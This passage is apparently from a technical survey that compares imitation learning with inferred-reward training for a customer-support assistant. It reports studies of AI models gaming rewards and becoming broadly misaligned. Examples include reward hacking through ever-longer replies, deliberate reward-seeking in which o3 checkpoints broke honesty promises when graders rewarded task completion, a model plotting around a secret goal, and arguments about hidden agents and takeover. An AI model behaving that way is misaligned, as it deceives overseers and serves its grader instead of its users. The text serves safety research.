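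These results count against the idea that the model becomes a different character everywhere. They explain less well why misalignment arises at all, because the secure and insecure datasets use the same prompts and so are equally distant from any test question. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) write in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the cause "remains contested", and that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data. Measured rates of misalignment also depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. Most plausibly, fine-tuning does change the model's representation of the author, with the largest effect on prompts like those in training.

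### Explaining the behaviour away

If a model draws conclusions about the demonstrator, a developer can try to influence those conclusions. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that accounts for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

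Tan and colleagues then trained a model on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that prompt, the model still wrote insecure code but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. The same prompt also reduced misalignment from a dataset about cheating on tasks and from one in which the assistant only professed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A prompt that described the coding task without mentioning flaws had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that an accurate instruction makes the bad replies less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model as a whole. They think the classroom requests worked in the same way.

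The unwanted behaviour can still be triggered, though. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models misbehaved under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on models trained on secure code. In another experiment, they used an instruction to take on unexpected characters to inoculate GPT-4.1 against adopting Hitler's identity. Most of the trained models then claimed the identity no more than 1% of the time, compared with 31% without inoculation. Repeating the instruction brought the rate to nearly 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often revived the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also concludes that inoculation lowers a behaviour's default rate but leaves it possible to elicit.

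Reversing the damage has similar limits. Wang and colleagues used 200 good examples to suppress misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports almost immediate recovery, but traces most of it to differences in response length. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

The support company could label the calls on which agents gave way to pressure and, during training, add an instruction to those calls saying that the agent gives way. An imitator would then learn to link that behaviour to the circumstances, without any reward. But the company would have to know which calls to label, and a caller might later use words that bring the behaviour back.

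### Implicit and explicit inference

Imitation and reward inference both involve guessing the demonstrator's purpose. In imitation, the guess is implicit and depends on what the model learned about people in earlier training. This helps explain why the background documents in the charter experiments could push models towards either motive.

The disadvantage is that nobody can inspect an implicit guess separately from the model's behaviour. A developer can at least run an explicit reward on test replies before training a policy on it, and check whether it scores disclosure above refusal when the caller claims to be a doctor.

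Training on a reward instead of imitating text doesn't remove the risk of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded bad advice or insecure code. It also became broadly misaligned in many of the subjects they tried, although the grader supplied only a score and no text to copy. A "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some of the models. A reward inferred from bad demonstrations would probably have a similar effect, because it would give high scores to the same kind of reply.

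In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to teach a model the narrow task without the broad harm. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned. Reward inference would have an advantage here only if it produced such a model, and no experiment has yet compared it with imitation on these datasets.

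### No search for a better reply

A perfect imitator repeats the agents' wrongful disclosures, but its training doesn't make it search for a reply that would score higher than any the agents wrote. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* gives this as the reason safety researchers have favoured imitation over training on a hand-written reward. Even lowering the sampling temperature weakens the argument that imitation is safer a little, because the model then gives the most common replies more often than they appear in the data.

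*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies the argument to the worst case, human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. A system that took control and allowed extinction would be an obviously bad imitation of a person, so a learner capable enough to be dangerous should imitate people too well to do this. The conclusion covers only extinction, since an excellent imitation of a fraudster would still commit fraud.

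Plain imitation minimizes the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the model, which heavily penalizes leaving out something the demonstrator does but only lightly penalizes adding something the demonstrator doesn't do. If a model copies the demonstrator exactly in 99% of conversations and does something the demonstrator would never do in the other 1%, this divergence is only $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$. The reverse divergence, from the model to the demonstrator, is infinite.

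### An imitator that asks

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design a learner for which they can bound the divergence in the direction that matters for safety. It considers many hypotheses about the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it takes seriously every hypothesis whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the likelier ones. It then gives each action $a$, after history $h$, the lowest probability that any serious hypothesis gives it:

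$$\pi^{i}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_\alpha} \pi'(a \mid h),$$

where $\Pi_\alpha$ is the set of serious hypotheses. These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the learner asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose a caller claims to be the customer's doctor, and under three serious hypotheses a human agent would disclose the file with probability 1%, 5% or 30%, and otherwise refuse. The learner gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of the three, so it discloses 1% of the time, refuses 70% of the time, and asks a human agent the other 29%. If one of the three hypotheses is true, the learner is never more likely to disclose or refuse on its own than a human agent would be.

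Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis always stays in the serious set with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. If $w$ is one in a thousand and $\alpha$ is one in a hundred million, the chance that it ever drops out is at most 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a human agent would email out the entire customer database with probability at most one in a billion on each step, whatever has happened before. As long as the true hypothesis stays in the set, the learner's probability per step, counting the times it asks, is at most twice the human's. Over 10,000 steps, that adds up to at most 1 in 50,000. Including the chance that the true hypothesis drops out, the total probability of the database being emailed out is at most 3 in 100,000.

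The probability of a disaster that builds up over many steps is harder to bound. Under the general theorem, as an event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, the limit on its probability under the learner also falls towards zero, but very slowly. With two possible actions, $w = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula gives a limit below 100% for a single step only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about $10^{-43}$. The theorem is more useful as evidence that such a learner is possible in principle than as a safety margin.

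A simulation gave more encouraging results. The learner imitated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, each ready to quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The learner started with about half a million hypotheses. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

The guarantees require that the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many settings. They also require a demonstrator who remains available and a value of $\alpha$ well below an unknown prior weight. The bounds on whole sequences of events further assume that an action has the same effects whoever takes it. Ordinary fine-tuning trains one network on a fixed dataset, and that network must produce an output even when the data support conflicting hypotheses.

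Emergent misalignment is an example of what can go wrong when a model guesses between explanations of its training data. "The author is malicious" and "the author is following an instruction to write flawed code" both fit replies that contain insecure code, but they predict different answers to a question about history. Cohen and colleagues' learner would ask when its serious hypotheses disagreed, whereas the fine-tuned model acts on a guess. A reward-based learner could also keep several candidate rewards and ask when they conflict, so imitation isn't the only approach that can offer this protection.

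### When the copy can't match the original

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a system that cannot reproduce the human's behaviour even approximately, so that what it does depends on how it approximates a goal it can't meet. The obvious remedy is to maximize something, either through inverse reinforcement learning or by having a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. Christiano calls this sensible and the only response that people really understand, but he still wants to repair direct imitation because maximization brings its own problems.

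*Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests that imitation suits very capable systems, while a user's approval suits weak ones that are unlikely to fool the user. Practical systems are likely to be strong in some respects and weak in others. Demonstrators can help by adapting how they do the task. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a classifier tries to tell the learner's attempts from the human's, and the human may inspect the classifier before deciding how to do the task. Support agents could similarly write replies that use only information the assistant will have.

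CeSIA's chapter explains that a model that copies people who know more than it does will make up facts. For example, an agent writes "I've confirmed your identity" after looking at a screen that the transcript doesn't record. An assistant trained on that transcript can learn to write the sentence without doing the check. Reward inference has the same problem if the reward model has access only to the transcript, because the sentence then looks like a sign of a good reply. To fix this, the company would have to give the learner access to the record of the check.

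### Planning better than the demonstrator

Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) raises a different objection. Human decisions come from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them should learn a similar planning process, but not exactly the right one. If people plan over a limited period, or want only a limited amount of something, the model might learn a version without those limits. Gaining power could then help it achieve almost any goal. Krueger is uncertain how much this matters, and suggests that small mistakes might be harmless or that developers could restrict the model to prevent planning.

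Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as the claim that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler description than "achieve it as a human would". They reply that a learner has to explain the whole dataset, and that a model that behaves like a person in most contexts and like a perfect planner in a few would be cumbersome to describe. They add that no human has ever planned by first taking over the world. Their argument is persuasive when the data contain long tasks that people handled in a recognizably limited way. But if every transcript ends within five steps, a planner that looks five steps ahead and one that looks ahead indefinitely can fit the data equally well, and the data don't show what either would do in a fifty-step billing dispute.

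Krueger's objection applies more strongly to reward inference than to imitation. Imitation risks producing planning that goes beyond the demonstrator's, and with reward inference the developer wants such planning.

Cohen and Hutter also answer the argument that an imitator might contain a hidden agent that behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goal later. They argue that such an agent would have no reason to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next training update. It would also do nothing during training except approve the output of the part that imitates people, so further updates would tend to gradually remove it. They point out that the original argument, by Hubinger and colleagues, concerned agents trained by reinforcement learning. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right about pure imitation, their reply doesn't apply to a policy that is later trained on an inferred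 reward.

### Bad examples and unfamiliar situations

A model that faithfully imitates human text also imitates the deceit in it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of the features that control emergent misalignment in four open models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Amplifying single features in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

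Fiction about AI can have a similar influence. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator of such stories couldn't take over the real world, because the human authors don't know how to. Their argument doesn't cover lies and manipulation, which human authors understand well. The objection about fiction applies equally to reward inference, since the policy and usually the reward model start from the same pre-trained network.

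A contributor to the forum discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, aren't safe in unusual circumstances. For example, a support agent who is careful with forty calls a day has never handled forty thousand at once with no colleague to consult. The agent's demonstrations provide no evidence about those conditions, whether a model imitates them or infers a reward from them.

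The most common technical objection is that imitation becomes unreliable on inputs unlike the demonstrations, where one error can lead to others. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list this among the standard weaknesses of fine-tuning in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. This weakness undermines Cohen and Hutter's premise that an advanced imitator will imitate well, at least for current models. Reward models have the same weakness. An imitator that guesses wrongly about the doctor makes a mistake whenever such a request arrives, but a reward model that makes the same wrong guess also trains the policy to prefer the mistake.

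## What happens when an inferred reward is optimized

Training a policy on an inferred reward changes the responses that the reward must score. Suppose the support company trains a classifier to tell the agents' replies from an early assistant's, and the agents usually write more. The classifier can learn to treat length as a sign of a demonstration, which works for nearly every reply in its training data. Reinforcement learning may then produce replies five times as long as any agent's. Neither the agents nor the early assistant wrote replies like that, so the classifier scores them by extrapolating from shorter ones. This kind of extrapolation helped T-REX's running robots because faster was better, but customers don't want ever longer replies.

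*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard study of this problem. It used reward models fitted to preference pairs. As optimization against a fitted model increased, that model's scores kept rising, but scores from a second reward model, which had supplied the preferences and stood in for the true reward, rose at first and then fell.

Rewards inferred from demonstrations fail in the same way. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write like a stronger one, using a discriminator's score as the reward. When they froze the discriminator after a warm-up period, the small model began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the stronger model's. When they kept updating the discriminator on the small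 model's latest responses, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

### A reward with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) made this failure easy to examine by restricting what the reward could measure. Its method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a separate language model, five describe the response's mix of topics, and one is its length. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to estimate the probability that the response is a demonstration, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability.

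GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, in reply to prompts from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each audience had its own classifier, but both shared a single policy, Qwen2.5-3B. In the main runs, the policy was first trained to imitate the demonstrations, then trained for 1,250 steps of reinforcement learning on the inferred reward with a small KL penalty. To measure quality, Wiliński and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare each trained model's responses with the original model's. It judged every pair in both orders, and they excluded pairs on which its two judgments differed.

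With a frozen reward, mean response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random demonstration above a random model response, fell to 0.076. It rated the model's response as more demonstration-like than a real demonstration about 92% of the time. The judge preferred the model's responses to the original model's in 58.1% of comparisons, versus 79.0% after imitation alone, so optimizing the reward undid most of the gain from imitation.

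Wiliński and colleagues then repeated the run but kept refitting the classifier on a mixture of the initial data and the model's recent responses. Mean length ended at 648 tokens, the AUC stayed near 0.54, and the win rate rose to 85.8%.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED without imitation first, refitted | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Imitation, then PARED, frozen | 58.1% | not tested |
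| Imitation, then PARED, refitted | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Imitation, then direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

In the last row, the reward was just the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. This is an important control because those scores add another model's judgement, which plain imitation doesn't use. On Qwen, maximizing this average made the imitator worse, while PARED, which learns from the demonstrations how to combine the scores with the other features, made it better. On Gemma, the direct reward beat PARED by 14 points, so the company would have done better to ignore the demonstrations at this stage. PARED's gain over imitation on Gemma also came mainly from the child audience, with no improvement for adults.

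The Qwen result (85.8% against 79.0%) is also less decisive than it looks. DPO, which here treated the demonstrations as the better responses and saved model outputs as the worse ones, came within 4 points of PARED. Without imitation first, PARED did worse than imitation, although it did better on a second dataset (71.7% against 56.1%). All the win rates come from one judge, and Wiliński and colleagues warn that some of the gain may reflect that judge's bias toward certain styles or lengths. Their error margins don't cover variation between training runs. The judge also rated overall quality for each audience, so a higher win rate could hide an increase in a rare but serious failure, such as disclosing an address.

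Freezing the reward isn't always harmful. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the frozen reward reached 83.7% after imitation and the refitted one 84.6%. Length was the one feature that the policy could easily push far beyond the range of the data. VARL, a method that combines an inferred reward with a verifier, had the same problem with length. But a developer has to know which feature to remove. Most reward models are also neural networks that take the whole text as input, so developers can't simply delete length or politeness from them.

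### Freeze or refit

The choice between a frozen and a refitted reward follows from what a classifier estimates. Consider one response, to which the demonstrator gives probability $p_{\text{demo}}$ and the model $p_{\text{model}}$. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and model responses, this response contributes

$$p_{\text{demo}} \log D + p_{\text{model}} \log(1 - D)$$

to its expected score. Setting the slope with respect to $D$ to zero gives $p_{\text{demo}}/D = p_{\text{model}}/(1-D)$, and so

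$$D^* = \frac{p_{\text{demo}}}{p_{\text{demo}} + p_{\text{model}}}, \qquad \log D^* - \log(1 - D^*) = \log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}}{p_{\text{model}}}.$$

The reward therefore measures how much more often the demonstrator gives a response than the model does, not how good the response is.

Suppose the agents end nearly all their replies with a polite sign-off that the early assistant seldom uses. When strangers ask for an address, the replies divide as follows:

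| Reply | Agents | Early assistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with sign-off | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| Refusal without sign-off | 15% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Disclosure with sign-off | 5% | 0.2% | 25 |
| Disclosure without sign-off | 0% | 15.8% | 0 |

A polite disclosure gets the highest reward because, although it is rare among the agents' replies, it is even rarer among the assistant's. With the early assistant as the reference model and a KL weight of 1, the best policy copies the agents and discloses 5% of the time. Halving the weight raises this to 7.2%, and halving it again raises it to 10.9%. Without a KL penalty, the assistant discloses every time and signs off politely. The classifier in this example is perfect and its data includes every kind of reply, so neither a better classifier nor more transcripts would help.

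Refitting the classifier solves this. If the assistant starts to give polite disclosures half the time, the refitted classifier has $D = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5) \approx 0.09$ for them, and their reward falls from 3.2 to −2.3. Training then makes them rarer until the assistant matches the agents. At that point, the disclosure rate is the agents' 5%, and the reward is flat because $D = 1/2$ for every response.

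This is a dilemma for the safety argument. Developers hoped to write down a goal once, check it, and use it to train an assistant that makes fewer mistakes than the agents who gave the demonstrations. A frozen reward can be reused in this way, but the model can exploit it. Refitting the reward removes exploits by pulling the model back towards the demonstrations, including their mistakes, and in the ideal case the model ends up where plain imitation would have taken it.

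Training in practice falls short of the ideal. PARED's classifier compares only eight features, so its reward becomes flat once the model's averages for those features, their squares and their products match the demonstrations'. The model therefore needn't copy a mistake that doesn't affect these averages, but the reward also can't discourage a new kind of disclosure that leaves them unchanged. On Qwen, judged quality improved during the refitted run after imitation even though a measure of the distance between the model's features and the demonstrations' roughly tripled, so closer matching didn't produce the gain.

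### Remembering old exploits

A classifier refitted only on the latest responses can also forget what it learned from earlier ones. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports this problem in RARO, which uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with the expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward for fooling the critic.

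RARO outperformed plain imitation on mathematics and poetry. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO solved 57.5% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 42.3% for imitation. GPT-5 preferred RARO's poems to the human originals 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for poems produced by imitation.

But the policy learned to cycle through patterns that the critic misjudged, returning to old ones after the critic had stopped training on them. Cai and colleagues countered this by drawing half of the critic's training examples from a store of all past answers. Without the store, the critic's performance fluctuated widely after about 300 steps, and it eventually rated every comparison a tie. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the mathematics problems was 41.3% with the store and 35.4% without it, compared with 35.7% for plain imitation.

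Their reward also became flat as the policy approached the expert. The first critic evaluated one answer at a time and was eventually reduced to guessing, which made training unstable. Comparing pairs of answers and allowing ties made the reward more stable, and the critic came to output a tie about 70% of the time. But if the policy's answers became indistinguishable from the expert's, the policy would have nothing left to learn from the critic.

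Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, analyse a compromise between freezing the reward and refitting it. They fill half of each classifier batch with the model's latest responses and half with slightly older ones, pairing each response with the demonstration for the same prompt. The optimal reward then compares the demonstrator with this mixture. In their example, the demonstrator gives response A 80% of the time and response B 20%, while the current model does the reverse. Using only the current model's responses for comparison gives A a reward 2.77 higher than B's. If older versions of the model gave each response half the time, the mixture reduces the gap to 2.01, so a sudden shift in the model has less effect on the reward.

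The older responses also affect the end of training. Suppose the model now matches the demonstrator, but the store still holds responses split evenly between A and B. By the same formula, A's reward remains about 0.77 higher than B's, which pushes the model to give A more often than the demonstrator does, towards always giving A. This is welcome if A is a refusal and B a disclosure, but if the agents' usual reply is wrong, it makes the error more common. The push fades as newer responses replace the old ones, so the method delays the flat reward but doesn't prevent it.

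Refitting on both old and new responses, instead of new ones alone, raised average win rates by 1 to 2 percentage points for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with demonstrations by GPT-5 Chat. The discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once during training instead of six times. This suggests that keeping old responses makes refitting more reliable, but the benefit is small.

### Recognizing the author

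A classifier can also separate demonstrations from model responses by their writing style, without learning anything about good conduct. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) identified this as a cause of reward hacking. They used demonstrations written by GPT-4 to train GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. A reward model trained on such data may learn to detect verbs GPT-4 uses often or the way it formats lists, and the smaller model would then be rewarded for sounding like GPT-4.

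Sun and van der Schaar address this problem by leaving the demonstrations out of the classifier's data. They fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's responses from those of the same model before fine-tuning. Since both sets of responses come from nearly the same model, the main remaining difference should be what the model learned from the demonstrations. They also tried using the demonstrations as positive examples, with responses from either version of the model as negatives. The classifier trained only on model responses gave the best results of the three, and matched or exceeded a reward model trained on human preferences.

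They tested the reward by sampling several responses from the fine-tuned model and keeping the highest-scoring one. GPT-4 preferred the chosen response to the fine-tuned model's ordinary output in 68% of comparisons on harmlessness and 93% on helpfulness. Choosing among samples optimizes the reward much less strongly than reinforcement learning does, because every candidate is something the fine-tuned model would write anyway. They left repeated refitting of the reward to future work, so their results don't show whether the frozen reward would remain reliable under stronger optimization. If the fine-tuned assistant copied the agents' disclosures, those disclosures would also be among the positive examples.

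Wiliński and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much authorship matters. Their classifier distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from another model's responses with an AUC of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC dropped to 0.68 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, using special instructions for the demonstrations and neutral instructions for the other responses. Much of the classifier's success therefore seems to have come from detecting which model wrote each response, even though it used only eight features.

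Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use both expert and model reasoning in their positive examples and in their negative ones. The positive examples include the model's own reasoning whenever it reaches the same answer as the expert's. The negative examples include expert reasoning with errors inserted, so an expert style no longer guarantees a high score. For each of nine combinations of model and task, they tried rewards that score every token, every fifteenth token or only the end. The best version beat plain imitation in seven of the nine.

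Optimizing the wrong form of inferred reward could leave a model much less accurate than imitation would. In experiments by Fanconi and colleagues on school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85.8% accuracy with a reward for the end of the solution and 38.4% with a reward for every token, compared with 70.1% for imitation. They also found that the learned reward could rise during training without a lasting gain in accuracy, which they could detect because the problems have known answers. A support company has no such answers for most replies, so it couldn't tell whether a rising reward meant better replies.

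The company could still borrow the idea of inserting errors. It could take refusals by its agents, add the customer's address, leave the sign-offs in place, and use the results as negative examples. This would teach the classifier that a polite disclosure is bad. The company would also be supplying information from outside the transcripts, because it would be specifying what counts as a mistake.

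### Reading the reward

A developer can examine an explicit reward before training anything on it. In PARED's frozen reward for adults, the coefficients on length and its square were +2.57 and +2.75, with length measured in units of 2,048 tokens. A negative coefficient on the square could have made the reward peak near the demonstrations' typical length. Because both coefficients were positive, these two terms always increase the reward as a response gets longer. From 574 to 1,480 tokens, they multiply the estimated odds that a response is a demonstration by more than 10, so someone who read the coefficients in advance could have predicted the failure.

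Even these coefficients need careful reading. The reward also includes products of features, so the effect of one feature can depend on another. In the reward for children, greater length counted for less in responses with a high helpfulness score and for more in those with a high harmlessness score. Both scores come from a language model, and the coefficients don't show how it arrived at them. Refitting can also change the reward, so the version a developer reads may differ from the one that trained the model. Cai and colleagues note that RARO's critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. They also could not easily extract a stable set of standards from the critic's written explanations of its verdicts.

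Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, go further and express the reward as a Python program, so anyone who knows Python can check what it rewards. A language model reads expert demonstrations and examples of other behaviour, writes candidate reward functions, and repeatedly revises the best ones using the cases they get wrong. In a set of maze tasks, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough to produce programs that perfectly separated expert states from other states in held-out data.

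A perfect score means only that the expert's states outscore the negative examples. For tasks in a phone's clock app, Sapora and colleagues took their negative examples from other apps, such as the calculator. A reward program that mostly checked which app was open could score well without checking whether the timer was set correctly. In one maze task, an agent trained on the inferred reward program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for an agent trained on the true reward. GRACE works best when the state is a short list of objects or numbers. Sapora and colleagues think neural networks are better suited to complex inputs, and they did not test GRACE on conversations.

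Inspecting an inferred reward can help a person notice a wrong rule, but it can't settle which goal the demonstrators had when several readable rewards fit the data. For example, "penalize disclosure to anyone who failed the identity check" and "penalize disclosure to anyone who gave no reason" are equally clear, and both may match every transcript. A manager who reads the second rule can see that it would let through a fraudster with a good story, and can reject it. This safety benefit depends on a reward simple enough to understand and a person who knows what the rule should be.

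### Models that aim for the reward

So far the policy has exploited rewards without needing any notion of what a reward is. A capable model might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

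Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguish seeking reward from doing what the developers want by changing what a model believes. They fine-tune one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards one thing and the developers want another. They fine-tune a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences. They count the model as more reward-seeking the more closely the copies' behaviour follows the grader's supposed preferences.

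One test used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The model had to either keep a promise of honesty or break it to complete a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, deliberate training in reward hacking increased the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 points.

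More varied training may not stop a model from guessing what each grader wants, because a model that guesses correctly scores well in every environment. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect models to rely on this strategy more as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

Plain imitation doesn't add this risk, because nothing grades the model's own responses. Reinforcement learning on an inferred reward does grade them, and that reward is probably wrong in places. A reward-seeking support assistant might learn to predict which replies the classifier would accept as an agent's, and adjust as the company refits the classifier. Reading the reward wouldn't reveal this, because the problem would be why the assistant follows it. Even under a good reward, the assistant could behave well and then stop when it believed that nobody was grading.

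This is an extrapolation. The o3 run was large and aimed at capabilities, and Højmark and colleagues did not test models trained on rewards inferred from demonstrations. PARED trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 1,250 steps, which may be far too little to produce the effect. Many developers also use reinforcement learning after imitation for other purposes, such as teaching a model to write code. If the support company buys a model trained that way, its assistant may already be a reward-seeker, whether the company imitates the transcripts or infers a reward from them.

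## Separating reward recovery from on-policy training

Most reward-inference methods change imitation in two ways. They grade responses with an inferred reward, and they train on responses the model has just written. It matters to the support company which change helps, because an inferred reward can be wrong or exploited. If most of the improvement comes from training on the model's own responses, the company might be able to get it without a reward model.

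### Compounding errors

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the best-known argument for on-policy training, which is that an imitator's mistakes can compound. If the imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert would reach, it can average as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. An assistant that errs on one step in 1,000 in those situations could therefore average 2.5 mistakes in a fifty-step billing dispute.

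Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, starts with ordinary imitation and then repeats three steps. The learner acts for itself, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

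The benefit depends on whether the expert can recover from mistakes. If the expert can repair any mistake at a cost of 2, the bound for the billing dispute falls from 2.5 to 0.1. If one mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound returns to 2.5. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in $T$ in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training.

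Recovery is often impossible in text, because a language model can't delete a token it has written. It can add a correction, which may fix a calculation but can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address. Wulfmeier and colleagues illustrated the role of recovery with a small navigation task in which the learner sometimes slipped off the path. When it could return to the path, training on its own attempts raised the success rate by over 11% compared with training on demonstrations alone. When it couldn't return, the difference was within the margin of error. An agent that uses software can recover from more mistakes, since it can close a file it opened by accident or delete a draft email before sending it.

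The quadratic growth also depends on how the imitator learns. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that language models already use. They assume that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, and that some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly. The imitator's shortfall in reward is then at most proportional to

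$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most that a whole episode can be worth, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The number of steps doesn't appear. If the company cares only about whether a conversation leaks data, $R$ is 1 however long the conversation lasts. Under these assumptions, an expert who is available during training brings no general improvement.

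In simplified experiments on text generation, Foster and colleagues also found that the imitator's performance was largely independent of length. For the support company, the assumption most likely to fail is that the model can reproduce the expert, because agents sometimes act on information missing from the transcripts. Foster and colleagues think that on-policy methods probably help in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

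### Two changes, four combinations

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, classify training methods by who wrote the responses. Responses from the current model are on-policy, and all others are off-policy, including those saved from earlier versions of the model. Asking also whether a method infers a reward gives four combinations:

| | Infers a reward | Infers no separate reward |
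|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | PARED, RARO, reward-learning fine-tuning | DAgger, self-distillation fine-tuning |
| **Off-policy** | Offline inverse soft Q-learning | Plain imitation |

The reward-learning fine-tuning algorithm in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* trains a separate reward model. Li and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation and, like SPIN, trains the model to favour each demonstration over its own response. On a 7-billion-parameter model already trained by plain imitation, this version raised the average score on six general benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03. This result can't separate the effect of using the model's own responses from the effect of comparing them with demonstrations, because both were introduced together.

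Their other results partly test whether up-to-date responses were the main source of the gain. The model's responses become less on-policy as training proceeds, until the algorithm generates new ones, so if they were the main source, generating them more often should have helped. With the same total training, generating responses 2, 10 or 16 times gave averages of 61.02, 61.03 and 60.25, which is no clear improvement. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model it may have helped slightly, with averages of 37.18, 37.69 and 37.57, but differences this small could be noise.

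Their experiment with a separate reward model also combined reward recovery with on-policy training. It used the 10,000 demonstrations that an existing reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness had rated highest, and the same model then graded the results. Reward-learning fine-tuning scored higher than plain imitation of those demonstrations. This is closer to a safety test than general benchmarks are, but a single score for both qualities doesn't show which of them improved.

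### A teacher that has seen the answer

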